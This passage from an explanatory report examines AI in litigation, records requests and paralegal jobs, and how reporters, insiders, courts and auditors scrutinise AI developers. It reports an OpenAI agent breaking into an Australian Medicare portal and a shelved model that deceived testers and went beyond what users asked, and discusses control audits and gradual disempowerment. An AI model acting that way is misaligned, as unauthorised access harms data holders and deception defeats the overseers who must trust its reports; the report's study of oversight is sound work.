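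AI probably helps plaintiffs more than defendants when both sides agree on which documents must be handed over, because the cost of reading them has been a greater obstacle for the poorer side. It helps plaintiffs much less when the company resists handing over documents, as the tobacco companies did, because the plaintiff then has to wait for a judge to rule.

### AI research and invented cases

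AI also helps lawyers with legal research and writing. In a randomised experiment in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic legal tasks with and without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview model raised their productivity by 34 to 140 percent on the tasks where it had a clear effect. It also introduced some invented material into their work, but students using a tool linked to a legal database made about as many such errors as students without AI.

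Other tests of legal databases were less reassuring. Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These figures include answers that cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support. The tools were from 2024, so the figures don't show how often today's tools make mistakes.

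Mistakes still reach the courts. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions about filings with AI-invented content, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The list had 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had grown by about five entries a day to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully, and the list misses errors that nobody noticed. But American federal courts alone receive about 300,000 civil lawsuits a year, so only a very small share of cases has led to such a decision.

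Penalties vary widely. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them. They had filed invented cases while defending the state's former prisons chief against a prisoner's lawsuit, so poor plaintiffs aren't the only ones who file them. Charlotin lists no penalty for a lawyer's filing in Maryland in January 2026 that contained both invented and misrepresented material.

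Pfefferkorn found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the lawyers caught submitting such filings mostly work alone or in small firms. Many plaintiffs' lawyers practise this way, and they have much to gain from AI but few colleagues to check its work. People without lawyers have nobody to check it. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits against employers, including Dell and Fox News, in which judges warned or punished self-represented workers over their use of AI. When a worker cites a case that AI invented, the employer can argue about the citation instead of how it treated the worker.

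Florida now requires people who file court papers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately. Checking that a case exists takes a minute or so, and software can do it, so invented cases should become easier to stop. It is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, because someone, or a better AI model, has to read it.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

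For two decades, people without lawyers filed about 11 percent of federal civil lawsuits, excluding those by prisoners. The share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 financial year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, covers about 2.8 million filings and reports a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. The agreement is reassuring but expected, since both papers count cases in the same courts.

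The yearly totals come from eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026):

| Year | Federal lawsuits by people without lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | About 23,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |
| 2026, to May | 29,323 |

The 2026 figure works out to roughly 70,000 lawsuits a year if the count began in January, but about 44,000 if it began in October, when the courts' financial year starts.

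AI is the most likely explanation. The increase is concentrated in cases such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. There is almost no increase in patent and securities fraud cases, which require more expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

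Lawsuits without lawyers are adding to judges' work. In the spring of 2025, they generated 158 percent more docket entries, such as motions, replies and orders, in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The number of these lawsuits in 2025 was about 80 percent above its 2005–2022 average, which suggests that each one also generated roughly 40 percent more entries, though the two figures cover slightly different periods and courts. The cases were not finishing any faster. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, so a plaintiff who needs eight orders to get a company's indexes may have to wait longer for each one.

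Few of the new litigants are likely to win. People who sued without a lawyer lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that winning is still "very, very, very rare". If 4 percent of the 18,500 extra lawsuits in 2025 succeeded, that would be about 740 wins. Some of those could expose real abuses by police forces or lenders in cases no lawyer would have taken on, so the whole increase should not be treated as a burden.

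### Requests for public records

Public-records offices, which reporters depend on as much as lawyers do, face a similar increase, though here the public is creating more work for the institutions. Requests to US federal agencies nearly doubled in five years, to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of staff who handle them stayed the same, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). On average, staff have about half as much time for each request.

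It is unclear how much of this comes from AI. The article attributes it to automated requests funded by right-wing donors, which simple software can send without AI. Many federal requests also come from immigrants who want their own files. In Albuquerque, where the city clerk suspects AI is a cause, requests have risen by 300 percent since 2017, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Public records in the age of artificial intelligence*, but ChatGPT wasn't released until 2022.

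Researchers who collected cases of AI text overwhelming public services found that records portals were among the most exposed. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that people were generating long, legally plausible texts and submitting them by hand. The researchers found no AI agents sending requests by themselves. In one German court case, the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

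AI can also make a public records request less likely to succeed. A speaker in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Open Records Realities* (2025) describes requests to Texas agencies, apparently written with AI, that tell the agency to preserve evidence as if a lawsuit were coming. The agency can then argue that it expects to be sued and withhold the records under an exception for litigation, a problem that a short, plain request would have avoided.

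Pennsylvania's open-records office estimates that it will need two or three more lawyers every year if requests keep increasing, at about $200,000 each, according to *Right-To-Know In PA During The Age Of AI* (2026). A frequent requester quoted there denies that the number of requests is the biggest drain on public money. Australia's government has considered bringing back application fees, which might deter careless requests but would also charge small newsrooms for every request they made.

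Experts in Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) suggest that agencies could instead use AI to find the documents and black out private details before a person checks them. One of the experts runs a company that sells AI to governments, but the idea is sensible. It would help most with requests an agency is willing to answer, and wouldn't help a reporter whose request embarrasses the agency.

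### What has happened to paralegals

Earlier automation did not shrink the paralegal profession. The United States had 254,000 full-time paralegals in 2000 and 378,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a government data series. The number has fallen by about 3 percent since 2022, but it fell by 12 percent between 2018 and 2019, so the recent decline may be random variation in the survey. The long rise also doesn't prove that software created work for paralegals. Law firms also used temporary lawyers to review documents, and this series wouldn't show job losses among them.

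Official forecasts have become steadily less optimistic:

| Forecast period | Jobs at the start | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | 285,600 | +15% |
| 2023–33 | – | +1.2% |
| 2024–34 | 376,200 | +600 jobs (about 0%) |
| 2025–35 | 404,900 | −1,100 jobs (−0.3%) |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made all four forecasts. Athens Technical College's *Paralegal Studies* quotes the earliest, and Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary* (2026) quotes the latest. The Bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* says that AI may reduce demand for these workers by making them more efficient.

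The latest forecast from the Bureau of Labor Statistics is a weak guide to the effects of AI because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. If progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to its *Employment Projections* (2026). The Bureau adjusts some forecasts for AI, including those for legal services, but only where it finds convincing evidence of a change.

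Hiring data show no collapse so far. Employers advertised 24,300 paralegal jobs in 2025, according to the recruitment company Robert Half. FindLaw reports that employment in legal services rose by 1.8 percent in the year to July 2026, to 1.245 million. However, firms with more than 500 lawyers hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025, which may be an early sign of lost training posts. Paralegals and legal secretaries interviewed for the Daily Journal's *AI reshapes legal support work, but paralegals see opportunity* (2026) described growing demand for experienced staff, which is less encouraging for beginners. Across the economy, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no drop in job advertisements at firms that had adopted more AI, but it didn't look at individual occupations.

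These totals are a very poor measure of oversight. Most paralegals help with contracts, property sales, wills, company paperwork and ordinary disputes. Of the 392,880 paralegals employed in May 2025, about 305,000 worked in legal services and 48,000 in government. Neither group is made up only of watchdogs, because a law firm may defend a polluter or sue one, and a government paralegal may help to prosecute fraud or to refuse a records request.

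Suppose 5 percent of paralegals, about 20,000, work on cases that hold powerful institutions to account. If AI eliminated a tenth of the other paralegal jobs, but cheaper cases created 2,000 new jobs in accountability work, total employment would fall by 9 percent while oversight improved. If instead half the accountability jobs disappeared and the other jobs were unaffected, the total would fall by only 2.5 percent. Telling these outcomes apart would require separate staff counts for plaintiffs' firms, legal aid offices and state attorneys general, which the Bureau's industry figures don't provide.

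## Reporters, insiders and courts that watch AI developers

The companies that build AI need watchdogs too. A reporter can sit through a council meeting or photograph a polluted river, but most of the important facts about an AI developer are on the company's own computers. They include test results, staff contracts and records of what an agent did overnight. The public learns about them when an insider talks, when a court or an agency forces the company to answer, or when the company decides to tell. Five disclosures from 2024 and 2026 came out in quite different ways:

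| What the public learned | Who brought it out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the shares of former staff who criticised it | Insiders, through a reporter at Vox | About five years |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI told the agency, and the government told the public | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI shelved a new model after safety tests | The *Wall Street Journal*, with the company's cooperation | Not known, but before the planned release |
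| Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic | Coxon himself, on social media | No delay |
| Why David Robinson left OpenAI | Robinson himself, in a magazine essay | Little or no delay |

### The exit agreements

From at least 2019, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement within a week of leaving, according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Piper wrote that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

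*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* includes both Piper's reporting and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. But a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. If a former employee holds $2 million in shares and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them over one critical interview, that interview has an expected cost of $200,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, gave up shares that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth to avoid signing.

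On 22 May, Piper published a second story, based on hundreds of leaked documents. Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures made his reply harder to believe, though they don't prove he had read the papers. A day later, OpenAI released most former employees from the clauses, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

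The agreements stayed out of public view for about five years, but OpenAI backed down six days after the first story about them. Publicity about workplace safety fines worked best where unions could act on it, and OpenAI's current staff may have played a similar role. They had their own shares to worry about, and rival companies were eager to hire them.

The story also made later disclosures less risky. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a group of OpenAI insiders took their complaints about the company's haste and its exit agreements to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* in June 2024. A year later, two non-profit watchdogs compiled *The OpenAI Files* from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, as Nolan (2025) described in Fortune. Much of that work was assembling what reporters and courts had already made public.

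### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually puts on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

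| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
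| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding and reporting the breach, but it waited at least 29 days after recording the incident and then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from strangers. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent did get public and non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

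Reporters and politicians then uncovered the delays, which neither side had much reason to publicize. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email. Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence, and on 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of it. The pages showed that staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

More reporters would probably not have uncovered the breach any sooner, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records and on a government server. The agency doesn't seem to have noticed anything until it read the email. For incidents like this, a legal deadline for telling the victim would help more than having more reporters. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the breach has strengthened its case.

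### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the company confirmed the report the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

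Jain had spoken to the *Journal* for its story, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Her cooperation makes it hard to know how much the newspaper uncovered and how much OpenAI was ready to say anyway. The story was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it also showed the company holding back a product for safety reasons. The public gained something from the reporting, because without it OpenAI could have vaguely announced a delay. Readers still have to trust OpenAI about how badly the model did, since the company ran the tests and set the standard.

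OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosures very differently. Three days after the Astra story, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quoted the company as saying the three had broken its rules and "the trust essential to our work." *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reports that they had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety group.

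Companies have legitimate secrets, such as unfixed security flaws, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared. But other employees will have noticed that an executive can discuss a model's deception with a newspaper, while a researcher who shares information without permission may lose their job. That gives the company much control over which of its problems become news.

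### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said his colleagues carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

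Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement about the plan is much better evidence, because he would know if Anthropic had one.

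David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. A week later, Simon interviewed him for the public radio network NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

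Both men offered informed judgments more than new facts. They had seen how decisions were made and gave up well-paid jobs, which is a reason to take them seriously. But people who resign in protest are usually the most worried, so their views don't show what most of their colleagues think. Hubinger's reply matters partly because he agreed with Coxon but stayed in his job.

Neither of them needed an investigative reporter, though Robinson probably benefited from Piper's work. Under the exit agreement OpenAI used until 2024, his essay could have put his shares at risk.

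### A few newsrooms, many headlines

A handful of newsrooms, none of them a local newspaper, did the original reporting behind these disclosures. Vox revealed the exit agreements, the *Journal* broke the Astra story, and ABC News obtained the Medicare email. Business Insider was first to report Robinson's departure, and *The Atlantic* published his essay.

Most other outlets repeated the stories. TechCrunch summarised Robinson's essay, for example, and Bot Mutiny, a small site about AI mishaps, summarised TechCrunch's article. Repetition helps a finding reach voters and regulators, but it takes little work and uncovers nothing new. Someone who saw twenty headlines about OpenAI that week might reasonably have overestimated how many reporters were investigating it.

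### Who pays for reporting on AI

Advertisers and subscribers pay for much of this work, but donors have become important. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit, trains reporters for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review* (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*). In October 2026 the center promised another $10 million in grants by the end of 2027, which can pay for new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

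| Programme | Money | Who provides it | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center grants | $10 million by the end of 2027 | Mostly one charitable funder, judging by past income | Newsrooms, series and other projects about AI |
| Lenfest Institute AI fellowships, latest round | $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits | OpenAI | AI specialists working in newsrooms |
| Pulitzer Center AI fellowships, 2026–27 | Up to $225,000 | The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit | Investigations by nine journalists |

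If a national reporter costs $150,000 a year, including editing and legal advice, Tarbell's $10 million would pay for about 53 reporters over the 15 months, nearly three times as many as the *Idaho Statesman* had before its layoffs. But Tarbell doesn't plan to spend all the money on reporters. Its first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton, and another NPR project will get $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). A podcast may explain AI well without uncovering anything a company wants to hide.

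According to the page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* in Manifund's grants database, Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, with 89 percent from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could therefore end a good deal of AI reporting.

Both funders also support research on the dangers of advanced AI, and Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, calls Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement." Both funders have also had financial ties to the AI developer Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, took part.

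Reporters who depend on these grants might write too much about extinction and too little about surveillance or jobs, or go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, though there is no good evidence that they do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests AI models for deception, wrote that Tarbell's reporters often ask better questions and make fewer errors than their senior colleagues. But he isn't a neutral judge, because he has directed $10,000 to Tarbell and its reporters interview him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reviewed Tarbell, was unsure that the field needed more money, because he never has trouble finding reporting on technology.

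The Pulitzer Center supports a different sort of AI story. Its new fellows, who include journalists in Malawi, Indonesia, Colombia and Jordan, will investigate data centres, surveillance and the models governments use to make decisions. The Center complains in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. Each fellow gets up to $25,000 for ten months, which buys much more in Malawi than in London. Funders who disagree about what matters offer some protection against a shared bias, though Tarbell has far more to spend.

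### When newsrooms take developers' money

OpenAI alone paid for the latest round of the Lenfest fellowships, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Half of its contribution is credit for its own products, which costs OpenAI less than cash and gets newsrooms used to its tools. Ben Werdmuller, who took part as ProPublica's technology director, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt pressure to be less careful with AI. His account is mildly reassuring about how ProPublica used AI, but it doesn't show whether the money affects how newsrooms cover OpenAI.

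Licence deals, in which a developer pays to use a publisher's articles, create a similar conflict. By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had signed deals with the owners of Vox, the *Wall Street Journal* and Business Insider, and with *The Atlantic*. These four publications ran the stories about exit agreements, the shelved model and Robinson's departure. Vox published its investigation before its owner announced a deal, so that story is weak evidence of how such money affects coverage. The other three ran their stories more than two years after their deals. Licence income therefore doesn't prevent all critical coverage, but outsiders can't count any stories that editors softened or dropped.

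Advertising provides better evidence. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante and colleagues compared how American newspapers covered safety recalls by different carmakers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by companies that had advertised with them more regularly. Readers presumably wanted to know about dangerous cars, so the pattern suggests the money influenced editors. A licence may have a weaker effect, because an AI company can't cancel a multi-year contract as easily as a carmaker can pull next week's advertisement. The pressure would be greatest when the contract comes up for renewal.

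Researchers could run a similar test on AI coverage. They would choose incidents that every newsroom knew about, such as the Medicare breach, and compare coverage by outlets with and without licence deals, before and after the deals began. They would need to control for outlet size, since publishers with deals tend to be large and would cover more AI news anyway.

Ownership creates conflicts of interest too. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, and Amazon, the company he founded, is a major investor in Anthropic. X, where Coxon published his criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the rival model Grok. SpaceX had no obvious reason to suppress criticism of its rivals, but a researcher with similar complaints about Grok might prefer to publish elsewhere.

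### Do AI developers weaken the institutions that check them?

Two works argue that the danger extends beyond any one conflict of interest. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, starts from the premise that courts, universities and the free press depend on relationships between people. Members of an institution learn a craft from each other, argue about decisions and take responsibility for them, which lets the institution correct its mistakes and keep the public's trust. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems damage these institutions because people lose expertise when they hand over the work that taught it, make decisions without the arguments that would have exposed their flaws, and deal with software instead of each other.

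The steps fit some of the evidence from audit and newsrooms. Junior accountants accepted uncertain AI output more readily than seniors did, and McClatchy's reporters objected to taking responsibility for stories they hadn't written. But Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion that current AI systems are a death sentence for civic institutions is much stronger than the measured evidence supports. For example, the AI of the 2010s seems to have made audits slightly more accurate. A tool can replace an argument between colleagues or give them more to argue about, depending on how they use it.

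*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can influence the state, and the state can then do less to restrain them. This can happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it. The paper argues that the process could become irreversible and end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

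Applied to the press, the argument might run like this:

1. AI answers take readers from news sites, and the sites lose income.
2. Newsrooms cut reporters, often starting with those who cover politics.
3. The newsrooms that survive get more of their money from AI developers and less from readers.
4. The developers become richer and more powerful, so they need closer watching.
5. With fewer independent watchdogs, the public is less able to stop the earlier steps.

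The evidence is uneven. The fourth step is clearly happening, but AI Overviews have probably reduced visits to large news sites by only 2 to 5 percent, and most of the newspaper closures happened before chatbots existed. Licences and grants make some newsrooms more dependent on developers, but no study has yet shown that this changes their coverage of AI.

The last step of the argument is currently the weakest. The two resignations, the Medicare breach, the Astra story and the dismissals all became public within 26 days in September and October 2026. Local newspaper closures did little to prevent this, because national and specialist outlets do most of the reporting on AI developers. As these companies become more important, stories about them attract more readers and donors.

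That protection may not last. National newsrooms have traditionally hired from smaller papers, where training posts are disappearing, though Tarbell's fellowships replace some of them. Coverage can also be plentiful but mostly unoriginal, as it was for Robinson's essay. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the argument, that AI developers unintentionally add to the press's financial weakness but remain under fairly intense scrutiny themselves.

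### Data centres and local newspapers

AI developers also need land, water and electricity, and the officials who approve their data centres often work in places with few reporters. In 2025 a developer wanted the city of Tucson, Arizona, to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. County officials had signed secrecy agreements and would not name the company behind it. Arizona Luminaria, a local non-profit news outlet, obtained a county memo showing that it was Amazon's cloud business. That August the city council voted unanimously against the project.

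The council might have refused anyway, because residents were already worried about water, and the developer kept pursuing the site without the city. But voters at least knew whom they were dealing with. The same memo could easily have stayed in a file in Alexander County, Illinois, which no reporter visits routinely. National technology reporters are unlikely to read the minutes of a rural zoning board, so the loss of local newspapers damages this part of AI oversight most directly.

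### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Government agencies can demand documents without waiting for an insider. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

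The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It may be enough for the agency to show that a company promised customers certain safeguards and didn't provide them. It doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous in general. The inquiry began in the summer, before the public heard about the Medicare breach, so news coverage of the breach can't have prompted it.

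The public may learn very little from the subpoenas for a long time, because the FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. The agency has also been less independent since President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Even so, Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models, a change that reporters cannot require.

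Lawsuits are slower still, but they put documents and testimony on the public record. In June 2025 a federal judge, ruling in a case brought by authors, described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, most in 2021 and 2022. Musk is also suing OpenAI, which he helped found. In that case, Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo he had sent to board members two years earlier about Altman's conduct.

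The authors wanted compensation and Musk owns a competitor, so neither sued mainly to inform the public. Their lawsuits still do so, at the litigants' expense. But the public learns only about the matters in dispute, and a settlement can end the disclosures early. No author or rival has an obvious reason to sue over a model's tendency to deceive its users, for example.

### Protection for insiders

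Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who go to the authorities, and much less often those who go to the press. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids large AI developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The law concerns catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

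Those limits exclude most of what insiders have disclosed so far. Coxon worked on training models, not on safety, and published his complaint on X. Robinson's job might well have qualified, but Robinson wrote a magazine essay instead of reporting to the authorities. The law would also be unlikely to help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, because an outside safety group isn't a protected recipient. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and reads some files falls far short of the threshold for a catastrophe.

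Other laws fill some of the gaps. Securities rules forbid companies from using secrecy agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers generally may not offer departing workers severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, although the ruling doesn't cover managers. Parts of OpenAI's exit agreements may therefore have been unenforceable. But former employees who could not mention their agreements could not easily find that out, and OpenAI withdrew the clauses only after leaks to a reporter.

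## Outside auditors for AI developers

Reporters, insiders and courts usually reveal a problem at an AI developer after it has happened. An outside auditor who regularly reads the company's records might find it sooner, without anyone having to risk a job or file a lawsuit. As newspapers cut watchdog jobs, AI developers have begun to create a few for outside auditors, though most of the profession's rules don't exist yet.

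### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
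2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people.

The design closely follows the auditing of listed companies, which have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission.

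The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors themselves have no deadline (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could hire one on 30 December and wait two years for a report.

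All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In 2023, seven companies made similar promises to President Biden, including a promise of some outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing. The new dates are an improvement because in January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor.

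Each company chooses its own auditor and negotiates the terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound because a company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, limit the work to minor risks and still keep its promise. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the commitments don't require publication.

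### The law in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing it. A company that used no outside assessors can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

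The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip the evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators are scarce, so companies may use the second exception often. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

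| | White House Accord | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outsider have to check? | Promised, with no legal force | No, but the company must disclose whether one did | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Who sees the result? | A committee of the board | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office, and the public at most in summary |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the AI Act |

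SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later find out whether the removed material was really a trade secret or just embarrassing to the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

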